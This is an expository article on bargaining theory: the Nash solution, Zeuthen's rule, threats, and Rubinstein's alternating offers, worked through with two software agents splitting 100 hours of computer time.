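# Bargaining between autonomous agents: when they yield and when they try to impose an outcome

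## What bargaining is and what it means to give in

Two parties bargain when both would gain from a deal, more than one deal is possible, and they disagree about which to make. Unions and employers bargain over wages, states over tariffs, and a lone seller and a lone buyer over a price. Since the mid-twentieth century, economists have studied bargaining mainly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. The same theory applies to autonomous agents, programs that make offers and choose actions without a person approving each step.

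For example, two such agents, A and B, might have to divide 100 hours on a shared computer. Each has jobs to run and prefers more hours to fewer. If they agree on a division, the scheduler carries it out; otherwise, neither gets any time.

### The parts of a bargaining problem

The possible deals are all the pairs of shares that add up to 100 hours or less. Each agent's fallback, which is what it gets if bargaining fails, is zero. The surplus is what the two agents together gain from a deal beyond their fallbacks, which here is the full 100 hours. If A could get 20 hours elsewhere by giving up its claim on the shared machine, the surplus would shrink to 80 hours.

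*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) defines bargaining as a situation in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, and neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Most later work starts from this definition. The second condition is strong, because it lets A refuse B a deal but not delete B's files. Nash also assumed that both sides are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Later theorists often drop one of these assumptions and work out which side gains.

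A deal is Pareto efficient if no other possible deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. If A gets 50 of the 100 hours and B gets 30, the deal is inefficient, because either agent could use the remaining 20. A split of 60 and 40 is efficient. Giving A all 100 hours is also efficient, however unfair it may be, because any hour for B would have to come from A.

Hours are only a proxy for what the agents value. If A has only one job to run, and it takes 60 hours, a sixty-first hour is worth nothing to A. Economists therefore assign each outcome a number, called its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Nash adopted an existing method that infers these numbers from choices between gambles. A gamble's utility is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If A is indifferent between 40 hours for certain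 and a coin toss for 100 hours or nothing, and we assign utility 0 to nothing and 1 to 100 hours, then 40 hours must have utility 0.5. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so a utility of 0.5 for both A and B does not mean that they are equally well off. In the 100-hour example, we assume that each hour is worth one unit of utility to whichever agent gets it.

Some bargains leave both sides better off because they value the same things differently. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions, including Jack's pen, which is worth 10 units to Bill and 1 to Jack. When Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) distinguished the search for such trades, the "efficiency" side of bargaining, from the "distributional" side, where more for one means less for the other.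 The 100 hours are a fixed quantity, so bargaining over them is purely distributional, which makes it easy to see who gives way.

### Conceding, compromising, surrendering, imposing

Suppose A opens by demanding 70 hours and B by demanding 60. Together they demand 30 hours more than are available, so at least one of them has to demand less or there will be no deal.

If A lowers its demand from 70 to 65, it has made a concession. A concession is a single move and need not produce a deal: A's 65 and B's 60 still exceed the 100 available hours by 25. If both keep conceding and settle on 55 for A and 45 for B, they have compromised, because each gets less than it first demanded but at least its fallback. B surrenders if it makes all the concessions, giving up its demand for 60 and accepting the 30 that A's opening demand left over. Surrender can still be rational, because B gets 30 hours more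 than it would with no deal.

An agent imposes an outcome when the other agent has no counter-offer that the first is free to accept. If A obtains administrator rights, books 90 hours for itself and leaves B with 10, B never agreed to anything, and Nash's consent condition excludes the case by assumption. A can also impose the split without force, by making a demand for 90 hours that it can no longer take back (a commitment, in Schelling's sense) and letting B find out. B may then formally accept 10 hours, but its only alternative was zero. An observer often cannot distinguish these two cases from each other or from a surrender by looking only at the final hours, since all three can end with 90 for A and 10 for B.

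Schelling argued that a bargainer makes the last, sufficient concession because he thinks the other side will not. This doesn't fully explain why either agent concedes, since the other side's firmness rests on the same kind of guess. Both agents know that each would take 1 hour over none. Whatever split they consider, at least one of them would have conceded more if pressed, and the other knows it, so there is, in Schelling's words, "no resting place."

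### The Nash demand game

A and B simultaneously name a number of hours each, without consulting each other. If the two demands total 100 hours or less, each agent gets what it named. If they total more, both get their fallback of zero. These are the rules of the Nash demand game, as given in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020), applied to the computer.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no side can gain by changing only its own. Suppose A asks for 63 hours and B asks for 37, which add up to exactly 100. A would get nothing if it asked for more, because the total would pass 100, and it would get less if it asked for less. The same holds for B. This reasoning applies to every exact split, including 50 and 50, 99 and 1, and even 100 and 0, where B gets nothing but would still get nothing if it asked for more. There are therefore 101 such equilibria in whole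 hours. Demands that add up to less than 100 are not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain by asking for the remaining hours as well.

So two perfectly rational agents that know everything about each other may end up at any of these splits. If either agent expects the other to demand 90, its best response is to demand 10. Each agent can work out the best response to what it expects, but rationality alone doesn't determine what it should expect.

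Unequal strength rules out some equilibria but leaves many others. If A has a fallback of 30 hours, splits that give A less than 30 are no longer equilibria, because A would do better to demand too much on purpose and take the fallback. Every split that gives A between 30 and 100 hours is still an equilibrium, so B, the weaker side, may get anything from 70 hours down to none.

The game also has equilibria in which the agents never reach a deal. If both demand all 100 hours, both get zero, and neither can do better by changing only its own demand, because the other has claimed every hour. In another equilibrium, the agents choose their demands at random and sometimes fail to agree. Suppose each asks for 40 hours with probability two thirds and for 60 with probability one third. Asking for 40 always succeeds, while asking for 60 succeeds only when the other asks for 40, so it also brings 60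 × 2/3 = 40 hours on average. Any other demand brings less, so neither agent can gain by changing its strategy. One time in nine, both ask for 60 and get nothing.

The loss grows as the two demands get further apart. If the demands are 10 and 90 instead of 40 and 60, the same calculation has each agent asking for 90 with probability 8/9. They then collide in 64 rounds out of 81, or about 79%, and average 10 hours each when they could have had 50, even though neither has made a mistake in its reasoning.

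Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) set out two ways to reach a single answer. One lists general properties that a solution should have and deduces the only outcome that has them all. The other models the negotiation itself as a game, in which each side makes a demand. In a 1953 paper quoted by Duman and Trockel, Nash conceded that this demand game "will generally have an infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points". He proposed to choose among them by blurring the boundary between compatible and incompatible demands.

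Suppose the agents are slightly unsure whether the machine has exactly 100 hours, so demands totalling just over 100 still go through with some probability *h*, which falls steeply as the total rises. Let *s* be the amount by which *h* falls for each extra hour. If A raises its demand *a* by one hour, it gains that hour with probability *h*, but the added risk to its whole demand brings an expected loss of *a* × *s*. At A's best demand the expected gain and loss are equal, so *a* = *h*/*s*. B faces the same *h* and *s*, so its best demand is also *h*/*s*. The two demands are therefore equal, and they approach 50 hours each as the uncertainty shrinks to nothing. If they were unequal, the agent demanding more would have more to lose if the demands failed, and so a stronger reason to reduce its own. With other utilities, the same procedure picks the Nash bargaining solution.

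Rational agents need not split evenly. In a paper they label preliminary, Duman and Trockel let the blur affect the two sides unequally and found that each efficient split then survives under exactly one weighting. In the computer example, at a total where *h* is one half, the weighting that picks 70 hours for A and 30 for B has A calculating with a success probability of about 61% and B with about 31%. This is an odd way to describe one shared uncertainty, because it amounts to the two agents disagreeing about the odds. But it shows that Nash's result is symmetric because he assumed a symmetric blur, and that an agent that sees less danger in overshooting gets more. *Nash's demand game and resource-allocation* (2025) adds that under various economically plausible kinds of blur the whole range of efficient splits can survive, in which case the blur does not select among them.

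### The ultimatum game

Changing who speaks first changes the prediction completely. In the ultimatum game, A makes one offer, which B can only accept or refuse. If B accepts, they divide the hours as A proposed. If B refuses, both get zero.

The reasoning works backwards from B's choice. If A offers B 1 hour, B gets 1 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so B accepts. A can predict this, so A offers 1 hour and keeps 99. B could announce that it will refuse anything under 40. If A believed this, A would offer 40, and the pair of strategies would meet the plain definition of equilibrium, since neither side would gain by changing only its own strategy. But once A has offered 1 hour, B would lose that hour by refusing. The announcement is therefore not credible, meaning that A has no reason to believe B will act on it. Game theorists rule out equilibria that depend on such announcements by requiring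 each strategy to be optimal at every point the game could reach, a condition known as subgame perfection.

A's bargaining power here comes entirely from the rules, which let it make the only offer. A doesn't need to be richer, cleverer or more patient than B. B can veto the offer, but the veto is worth almost nothing if A is sure B will never use it.

People do refuse offers in ultimatum games. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Responders refused less often when the share or the sum was larger. Anger may partly explain refusals, but responders also seem to care how a refusal affects the other person. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* reports that participants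 refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game, but only 6.5% in a variant where refusing could not affect the proposer's share.

These refusals count against the prediction only if utility depends on hours or money alone. Suppose B loses half a unit of utility for every hour by which A is ahead. An offer of *x* hours is then worth *x* − ½(100 − 2*x*) = 2*x* − 50 to B. This is negative for any offer under 25, so B would rather both get zero than accept, and A must offer at least 25 if it knows this. B's dislike of being behind makes its veto credible and raises its share from 1 hour to 25.

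### Agents that learn

The reasoning so far does not require the agents to have any experience. Many programs instead have a lot of experience and no theory of the opponent. A learning agent changes its behaviour in response to the results it gets. It has a set of possible actions, a reward (a number it receives after acting), and a rule for using the reward to update its choices.

Suppose A is such an agent and plays the demand game repeatedly, each time demanding 40, 50 or 60 hours. Its reward is the number of hours it gets. It stores an estimate of the reward from each demand, starting at 45 for all three. After each round, it moves the estimate for the demand it just made one tenth of the way towards the reward it received. It usually makes the demand with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another at random. B is a program that always demands 60.

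A demands 60, collides with B and gets 0, so its estimate for 60 falls from 45 to 40.5. It then tries 50, with the same result, and that estimate also falls to 40.5. When it tries 40, it gets 40 hours, and the estimate for 40 falls only to 44.5. From then on A mostly demands 40, and its occasional experiments with 50 and 60 push those estimates towards zero. A has given in to B, although its code contains no reference to yielding. If B had always demanded 40, the same program would eventually have settled on 60.

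The designer of a fixed negotiating rule, such as "open at 70, come down 5 hours a round, stop at 50", can work out every concession in advance. The designer of a learning agent chooses the reward and the updating rule, but the same program can become stubborn or soft depending on whom it meets while learning. If its operator turns off the updating before deploying it, the agent also follows a fixed rule from then on, though one that nobody wrote down. A fixed rule has an advantage over a learner, as B's 60 hours show, because an opponent cannot teach it to ask for less. Its disadvantage is that it can deadlock with another rigid rule, so two programs that always demand 60 hours will never get anything.

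*Negotiation as a Learning Process* lists several views of what bargaining does. One is that bargaining is a charade in which the parties already share an unstated understanding of the final terms and use bids and threats to satisfy third parties. Observers have often applied this view to industries with a long history of union contracts. Where it holds, there may be little to explain, but two agents that have never met have no such understanding. They face 101 exact splits, any of which would hold once both expected it. How do they settle on one split, and what makes them miss all of them?

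## How fallbacks and the power to hurt set the terms

One way to single out a split, which Nash used in 1950, is to start from the properties that a reasonable settlement should have and ignore the agents' offers. The resulting settlement depends on both agents' fallbacks, so an agent can improve its terms by raising its own fallback or lowering the other's.

### Nash's solution

Economists usually give Nash's conditions as four axioms:

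- No other possible deal would make both sides better off.
- The choice of deal does not depend on the units we use for either side's utility.
- If the two sides are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- Removing deals that the two would not have chosen anyway does not change their choice.

Nash took the axiom about equal gains to mean that the two bargainers are equally skilled. He defended the axiom about removed deals by arguing that two rational people who would settle on a certain deal should be willing to rule out some of the others in advance, since they would not have chosen them.

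The only deal that satisfies all four axioms is the one with the largest product of gains over the fallbacks:

(A's utility − A's fallback) × (B's utility − B's fallback)

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 hours, and A has a fallback of 20 hours while B has none. A split of 60 for A and 40 for B gives each a gain of 40, so the product of the gains is 40 × 40 = 1,600. No other split gives a product as high. An even split gives 30 × 50 = 1,500, and a split of 70 and 30 gives 50 × 30 = 1,500. At 60 and 40, each agent gets its fallback plus half of the 80-hour surplus. A's share is therefore 50 hours plus half the difference between the two fallbacks, so each extra hour of fallback adds half an hour to A's share, even though A never uses the fallback.

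The axioms lead to this product as follows. We can choose units so that the deal with the largest product gives each side a gain of exactly 1. No possible deal can then have gains that total more than 2. If one did, the two sides could draw lots between it and the deal at (1, 1), giving it a small chance, and their average gains would have a product above 1, the largest possible. All possible deals therefore lie within the symmetric set of all pairs of gains totalling 2 or less. In that set, the efficiency and symmetry axioms select (1, 1), and removing the deals that were never available leaves that choice unchanged.

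Equal gains in hours are a special case. In Nash's barter example, Bill gains 12 units and Jack 5, a product of 60. If Jack also handed over his hat, which each values at 2, the gains would be 14 and 3, and the product only 42. Bill gives up his ball in Nash's solution although he values it more than Jack does, because without money he has few other ways to compensate Jack. If the numbers were dollar values and the two could use cash, they would trade only goods that the recipient values more, gain $18 in total, and use a payment to leave each with a gain of $9. Nash showed more generally that bargainers who can use money make equal money profits.

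### Unequal weights and risk aversion

Many real bargains split the surplus unevenly. Economists often describe them with a weighted version of Nash's solution, which drops the symmetry axiom and raises each side's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying the gains. If A has a weight of 0.75 and B has 0.25, A gets three quarters of the surplus. When they are dividing 100 hours and their fallbacks are 20 and 0, the surplus is 80 hours, so A gets 20 + 60 = 80 hours and B gets 20.

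The weights describe A's greater strength but don't explain it. An explanation has to come from elsewhere, such as the two sides' patience in a model of alternating offers. An observer who sees only the final split can't tell whether A has a heavy weight or a good fallback, because A would also get 80 hours with equal weights and a fallback of 60. The two cases differ in how much B gains from improving its own fallback. With equal weights, 10 more hours of fallback bring B 5 more hours in the deal. With a weight of 0.25, they bring B 7.5, because B gains the full 10 hours and loses only a quarter of that from its share of the smaller surplus. A side with less weight therefore gains more from improving its fallback.

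Attitudes to risk can also make the split unequal. Suppose both fallbacks are zero and A's utility is the square root of its hours, while B's is still the number of hours. A would then accept a certain 25 hours instead of a coin toss for 100 hours or nothing, while B would insist on 50. Nash's solution maximises the product of their utilities, √*x* × (100 − *x*), where *x* is A's share. At an even split, moving one hour from A to B would lower A's utility by only about 1% and raise B's by 2%, so the product would grow. It stops growing when the two percentages are equal, which happens when A has 33⅓ hours and B has 66⅔.

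The axioms do not involve any fear of a breakdown, but *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) reaches a similar result from a model that does. Each side chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk that the talks fail. Two identical sides split evenly, while a side that is more averse to risk gets a smaller share. This works against weak bargainers in practice, since a side that badly needs its first few hours has good reason not to gamble with them. But if the deal itself has an uncertain payoff, a risk-averse side can sometimes get better terms, because the other side has to offer more to make the deal worth accepting.

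### Zeuthen's rule

Nash's axioms identify a deal but leave out how the two sides reach it. Twenty years earlier, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed a rule for who makes the next concession. At any point, a side can accept the other's current offer, or hold out for its own demand and risk an impasse. Zeuthen compared how much risk each side could tolerate:

willingness to risk conflict = (own demand − other side's offer) / (own demand − own fallback)

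Each side's fraction is what it loses by giving in divided by what it loses if the talks fail. The side with the smaller fraction concedes.

Say A demands 90 of 100 hours and B demands 60, with fallbacks of 20 and 0. B's demand leaves A 40 hours, so A's willingness is (90 − 40)/(90 − 20) = 50/70, or about 71%. A's demand leaves B 10 hours, so B's willingness is (60 − 10)/(60 − 0) = 50/60, or about 83%. A's figure is lower, so A concedes. In a division like this one, the top of the fraction is the same for both agents because it is the amount by which their demands overlap, so the agent that demands the larger gain over its fallback concedes. If A's fallback were 35 instead of 20, its willingness would rise to 50/55, or about 91%, and B would concede.

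The rule leads to Nash's solution because comparing the two fractions amounts to comparing two products. A's fraction equals 1 − 20/70 and B's equals 1 − 10/60. A's is smaller because 20/70 is larger than 10/60, or equivalently, because 20 × 60 is larger than 70 × 10. The product of gains is 1,200 under B's proposal and 700 under A's. So the agent whose proposal has the smaller product concedes.

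Suppose each agent concedes just enough, in whole hours, that the other becomes the one less willing to risk conflict. A drops from 90 to 79, which raises the product under its proposal to 59 × 21 = 1,239. B then drops from 60 to 58, A to 77, B to 56, and so on. Each new proposal has a higher product than the other agent's current proposal, until A reaches 60 and B reaches 40, where the product is at its maximum of 1,600.

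It is less obvious why the side with the lower tolerance should concede. A's 71% is the greatest risk it would accept, not an estimate of how likely B is to refuse. Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, derived the rule from assumptions about how each side estimates the other's likelihood of refusing. Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, lists these assumptions: both sides follow the same strategy; each correctly estimates the probability that the other will refuse; a side is at least as likely to refuse when it would lose more by giving in; and a side concedes only if doing so raises its expected utility.

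If both agents' estimates are correct, the example has three possible outcomes: A yields and B stands firm, B yields and A stands firm, or both choose at random, with A refusing 83% of the time and B 71%. In the random case, the talks would fail about 60% of the time. The assumption about agents that lose more by conceding rules out every outcome except the one in which the side less willing to risk failure yields. The derivation is convincing for two agents that reason identically and know each other's utilities. Otherwise, each agent could expect the other to yield for any number of reasons, and both could be wrong.

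### The monotonic concession protocol

In a 1994 book, the computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin built these ideas into software agents. They considered programs with different goals, whose designers could agree on public rules of negotiation but not on what the programs should want. Their monotonic concession protocol is one such set of rules, and the Zeuthen strategy is one way for an agent to negotiate under them.

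Under the protocol, as Endriss describes it, both agents propose a deal at the same time in each round. The first proposals can be anything, but in later rounds each agent must either repeat its last proposal or make one that is better for the other agent. They reach agreement when one agent proposes a deal at least as good for the other as the other's own proposal. If both proposals meet this condition, a coin toss decides between them. If neither agent concedes in a round, the talks end and both get their fallbacks. An agent using the Zeuthen strategy opens with the deal it likes best. It then concedes whenever it is no more willing to risk conflict than the other agent, and concedes just enough to make the other agent the less willing of the two.

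With a finite number of possible deals, the process must end. Each agent can check that the other has really conceded using only its own utility function. But to make a concession, it must know what the other agent prefers, and to apply Zeuthen's formula, it must also know the other's fallback.

An agent that follows the strategy is not easy to exploit through stubbornness. In the example above, if B refuses to move from 60, A comes down to 79 and stops, because B is now less willing than A to risk conflict. If B still refuses, the talks end with 20 hours for A and none for B. Stubbornness can work at the last step, however. Suppose A's fallback is 21, A demands 61 and B demands 40, so they are one hour apart. Both proposals have a product of 40 × 39, so the strategy has both agents concede. If B knows that A will concede, B can hold its position and be certain of getting 40 hours. If A reasons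 the same way, neither concedes and they lose the deal.

Endriss repairs the strategy by having the agents randomise at this step, with probabilities that make neither option better than the other. In this example, each agent would refuse to concede with a probability of 1 in 79, so the talks would fail about once in 6,200 negotiations. That is a small loss, but the need to randomise shows that the original strategy was not quite an equilibrium. Endriss also points out that one round would be enough if both agents submitted a proposal and the proposal with the larger product won. This protocol reaches the same deals with less communication, but an agent that does not already accept Nash's solution has no particular reason to agree to it.

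The protocol can reward lying even when both agents follow it. In one example that Endriss discusses, two postal workers, Ann and Bob, both have letters for the same two addresses. One address is 2 units from the post office, and the other is 1 unit away in a different direction. Alone, each would walk 6 units. If they divide the addresses, whoever goes to the far one saves 2 units and whoever goes to the near one saves 4. The product of their savings is the same whoever takes which address, so they toss a coin and save 3 units each on average.

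Suppose Bob hides his letter for the near address. He then appears to face a walk of only 4 units without a deal. Sending him to the far address would seem to save him nothing, so the product-maximising deal sends him to the near one, where he also delivers the hidden letter. He is certain to save 4 units, and Ann is certain to save 2. Bob has gained by making his fallback look better than it is. An agent can do this under any procedure that relies on declared fallbacks and cannot check them.

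### Threats that change the fallbacks

In 1953, Nash relaxed his consent condition and extended the theory to situations in which threats matter. Each side first chooses a threat, which is what it will do if there is no deal. The two then bargain, and their fallbacks are the outcomes they would get if both carried out their threats.

Suppose that without threats, both fallbacks are zero and A and B would each get 50 hours. A can corrupt B's stored results, which would do damage worth 35 hours to B and take A 5 hours of effort. B can flood A's network connection, which would do damage worth 10 hours to A and take B 10 hours of effort.

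If only A makes its threat, the fallbacks become −5 hours for A and −35 for B. The surplus grows to 140 hours, because a deal now spares them the damage as well as giving them the machine. Each gets its fallback plus half the surplus, so A gets −5 + 70 = 65 hours and B gets −35 + 70 = 35. If B makes its threat too, the fallbacks fall to −15 and −45, the surplus grows to 160, and the split is still 65 to 35. B's threat gains it nothing, because it lowers both fallbacks by 10 hours and the split depends only on the difference between them.

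In this setting, a threat gains the threatener half the difference between the hours' worth of harm it would do to the other agent and the hours' worth the threatener would lose by carrying it out. A's threat gains it (35 − 5)/2 = 15 hours, and B's gains it (10 − 10)/2 = 0. The most destructive threat is therefore not always the best. If A could instead do 60 hours' worth of damage but would lose 40 itself, the threat would gain it only 10. A threat that would hurt the threatener more than the other agent makes the threatener's terms worse. This rule holds as long as each hour is worth the same to both agents and neither has run out of hours to give up. If A could do 105 hours' worth of damage and lose only 5, it would get the entire machine, and B would agree to a deal that left it only its data.

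B can use the same rule to decide how to protect itself. Each hour B cuts from the possible damage gains it half an hour in the deal. A backup that cut the damage from 35 hours to 5 would make A's threat worthless, so B should be willing to spend up to 15 hours on it. B would gain just as much from a change that raised A's own loss from attacking from 5 hours to 35.

Two competing firms can be in a similar position. *On the Nash Solution* points out that earlier theories of duopoly treated the two sellers' interests as wholly opposed, while Nash's theory covers cases where both could earn more by cooperating. In such cases the threat might be a price war, and the firm that would lose less in it would get the better terms.

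In the model, A never has to corrupt anything, because two rational and fully informed agents always make a deal. A gains the 15 hours only because B believes it would carry out the threat. But once the talks have failed, A would lose 5 hours and gain nothing by carrying it out. Nash assumed that the sides are bound to carry out their threats. If B knows that A is free to change its mind, the threat is not credible and the split goes back to 50 and 50, unless A has found some way to bind itself.

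### Two other solutions

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a single deal. They replaced the axiom about removed deals with the requirement that if B's best possible result improves for every amount A might demand, B should not end up with less.

Nash's solution can fail this test. Suppose the best available pairs of gains, with A's gain listed first, lie on straight lines from (0, 100) to (75, 75) and from there to (100, 0). Nash's solution gives each agent 75. Then new deals become possible, and the best pairs lie on a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 70). Whatever A demands, B can now get at least as much as before. But Nash's solution picks the pair with the largest product, which is now (100, 70), so B's gain falls from 75 to 70.

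The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. A simpler rule, the equal-gains solution, gives each side the same gain over its fallback. When A and B divided 100 hours with fallbacks of 20 and 0, both rules would have given the same split as Nash's, 60 and 40. The three rules give different splits once the agents' uses for the hours differ.

Suppose the fallbacks are zero and the agents cannot pay each other. An hour is worth 1 dollar to A and 2 dollars to B, but B has only 60 hours of work. A could gain at most 100 dollars and B at most 120.

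| Solution | Hours for A | Hours for B | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | $50 | $100 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 62.5 | 37.5 | $62.50 | $75 |
| Equal gains | 66.7 | 33.3 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each agent gets 62.5% of its maximum. If B's workload grew from 60 hours to 100, it would raise B's share to 50 hours, although B would not come close to using all 100. Nash's solution and equal gains would not change. But equal gains requires a common unit for comparing A's and B's gains. Dollars provide one here, but Nash's utilities do not, and if we counted B's gains in half-dollars without adjusting A's, the equal-gains split would change.

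Being able to hurt the other side is an advantage under all three solutions, because each starts from the fallbacks. If A threatens to do 35 hours' worth of damage and would lose 5 hours itself, equal gains also gives A 65 hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 56, because A's largest possible gain is then 105 hours and B's is 135. A still benefits from the threat under that solution, but by less.

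### Whether such terms are fair

In 1955, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to work out a fair division of playing time between two musicians, Matthew and Luke, who disturb each other when they play at once. Matthew, who plays the trumpet, would rather they both play than neither, while Luke, who plays the piano, would rather have silence. Matthew can therefore bear the noise better if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's method gave him 26 evenings and Luke 17.

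The political philosopher John Rawls objected to this method. He changed the example so that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. The same method would then make it fair for Matthew to play as often as he liked. Rawls concluded that a division according to "threat advantage" is not fair, because it is based on the two sides' existing preferences and positions, whether or not these should count. He kept this view in his later work. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes his requirement that a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time within any society". In the computer example, Rawls would object that B loses 15 hours only because A can damage its data.

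A common reply is that a bargaining solution predicts what rational agents will agree to but does not justify it. Rawls objected only to using game theory to define fairness, not to its mathematics or its account of how self-interested agents behave. Nash was less clear in his wording. He described his solution as the satisfaction each side should expect, but also called the possible agreements "fair bargains". Experiments with people have not consistently supported any one solution's predictions, and some pairs settled on an easily understood deal that suited both.

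The other reply is that an arbitrator needs a solution that both sides will accept. If A could get 60 hours elsewhere, it would reject an even split, however fair. This is a good reason to respect fallbacks, but it does not require an arbitrator to count threats. A would have the 60 hours if it left B alone, while B's fallback is −35 only because A would attack. The philosopher David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from rational bargaining, similarly did not let his bargainers start from what they could gain by coercion. Fisher and McClennen also argue that Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off, needs a model of bargaining that is not based on threat advantage.

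An arbitrator following this approach would set both fallbacks to zero in the computer example and propose 50 hours each. B would accept, but A could expect 65 hours by refusing arbitration and making its threat. If a rule has to give everyone more than they could get without it, it may have to reflect A's power. To get A to accept 50 hours, someone would have to make the attack impossible or worse for A, or A would have to care about fairness for its own sake.

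## Patience, deadlines and outside options

Nash's axioms and Zeuthen's rule leave out time, so a deal after a year of talks counts as much as the same deal today. Real bargainers usually lose something by waiting. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, showed that if two sides take turns making offers, these losses can be enough to determine the split. Neither side has to threaten damage, and the theorist doesn't have to assume what a reasonable settlement looks like.

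### Taking turns

A proposes a division of the 100 hours, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, one round passes and B makes a proposal. They keep alternating until one accepts. Each agent has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its patience. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values 50 hours agreed in the next round as much as 45 hours agreed now. Both agents know both discount factors, and each accepts when it is indifferent between accepting and refusing.

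Suppose first that the deadline is after three rounds and both discount factors are 0.9. Round 3 is an ultimatum game, so A claims all 100 hours. In round 2, A would refuse anything below 90, so B offers 90 and keeps 10. In round 1, B could get 10 hours by waiting a round, which is worth 9 to it now, so A offers 9 and keeps 91. With a deadline after two rounds, B would make the last offer and A would get only 10. Making the last offer matters less when the deadline is further away. A gets 52.4 hours with 50 rounds and 52.9 with 51.

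Rubinstein's game has no deadline, so there is no last round to reason back from. But the game looks the same every time A is about to propose, and we can look for shares that stay the same too. Let *x* be A's share whenever A proposes, and *y* be B's share whenever B proposes. Each agent offers the other just enough to make it indifferent between accepting now and making its own proposal a round later:

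100 − *x* = δ2 × *y*

100 − *y* = δ1 × *x*

Here δ1 is A's discount factor and δ2 is B's. Replacing *y* in the first line with 100 − δ1*x* gives

*x* = 100 × (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2)

If both discount factors are 0.9, A gets 100 × 0.1/0.19, or about 53 hours, and B gets 47. A is ahead only because it proposes first. If B's discount factor falls to 0.8, A's share rises to 100 × 0.2/0.28, or about 71 hours. B could refuse the remaining 29 and claim 36 in the next round, but after the delay those 36 hours would be worth only 29 to it.

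These shares are the only equilibrium outcome, even if the agents are allowed to behave less regularly, as a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton shows. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9 and the least A could get as the proposer in any equilibrium is 40 hours. Then A would never accept less than 36 from B, because it could wait a round and get at least 40, which is worth 36 now. B could therefore never get more than 64 as the proposer. That is worth 57.6 to B a round earlier, so B must accept any offer above 57.6 now. A is then sure of 42.4 hours, which contradicts the assumed minimum of 40. The same argument raises any guess below 52.6 for the least A could get as the proposer, and the reverse argument lowers any guess above 52.6 for the most it could get.

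The less patient side does even worse if each round of delay takes away a fixed number of hours instead of a percentage. Rubinstein showed that if A loses 1 hour per round and B loses 2, A gets all 100 hours when it proposes first. If A loses 2 hours per round and B loses 1, A gets only 1 hour when it proposes first. A percentage loss protects the weaker side a little because it is smaller for an agent with a small share, while a fixed loss is just as large for an agent that expects almost nothing.

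### When offers follow quickly

The advantage of going first shrinks as counter-offers get faster. Say a day's delay multiplies the value of a deal by 0.9 for A and by 0.8 for B. With one offer a day, A gets 71.4 of the 100 hours if it goes first and 64.3 if B does. With one offer an hour, A gets 68.1 if it goes first and 67.8 if B does. As the time between offers approaches zero, both figures approach 67.9.

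That limit is a weighted Nash solution, in which each agent's weight is inversely proportional to the rate at which it loses value. A loses about 10.5% a day and B about 22.3%, so A has a weight of 0.68 and B 0.32. A difference in patience is therefore one possible explanation for the unequal weights economists use to describe lopsided bargains.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, established this link for two versions of the game. In one, the bargainers are impatient. In the other, they don't mind waiting, but each refusal risks ending the talks for good. As that risk shrinks, the split approaches Nash's solution with equal weights and the breakdown outcomes as the fallbacks.

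The quick-offer limit may not hold when the agents can trade only whole hours. Suppose a round of delay reduces the value of a deal to each agent by half a per cent. If B expects 40 hours and A offers 39, B does better to refuse, because 40 hours a round later are worth 39.8 now. B's refusal is therefore credible, as it would be if B expected 10 hours or 90. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, point out that once the loss from delay is less than the smallest unit the sides can trade, every division is an equilibrium again. They think the problem is usually minor, since people can divide money more finely than they perceive the loss from a short wait. Software that exchanges a thousand offers a second over whole hours of computer time could easily be an exception.

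### Outside options are not fallbacks

Now suppose that A, after refusing an offer, can walk out and take 30 hours on another machine. The two agents are equally patient, offers follow one another quickly, and B has no alternative. The split stays at 50 hours each, because A can expect 50 by staying and would never leave for 30, and B knows this. If A could get 60 hours on the other machine, it would leave unless B matched that, so B would concede 60 and keep 40.

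The result changes if A can't choose to leave and gets the 30 hours only when the talks collapse. The 30 hours are then a fallback, and A gets 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65. The same holds if the agents are dividing 100 hours a week and A can use 30 hours a week elsewhere for as long as they disagree.

| A's alternative | A's share if it is an outside option | A's share if it is a fallback |
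|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 50 | 50 |
| 30 hours | 50 | 65 |
| 60 hours | 60 | 80 |
| 80 hours | 80 | 90 |

An outside option sets a minimum for A's share, while each extra hour of fallback raises the share by half an hour. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein apply this distinction to strikes, where the fallbacks are what the firm and the workers receive while the strike lasts. A worker's chance of a job elsewhere is an outside option, so it affects the wage only if that job would pay more than the settlement.

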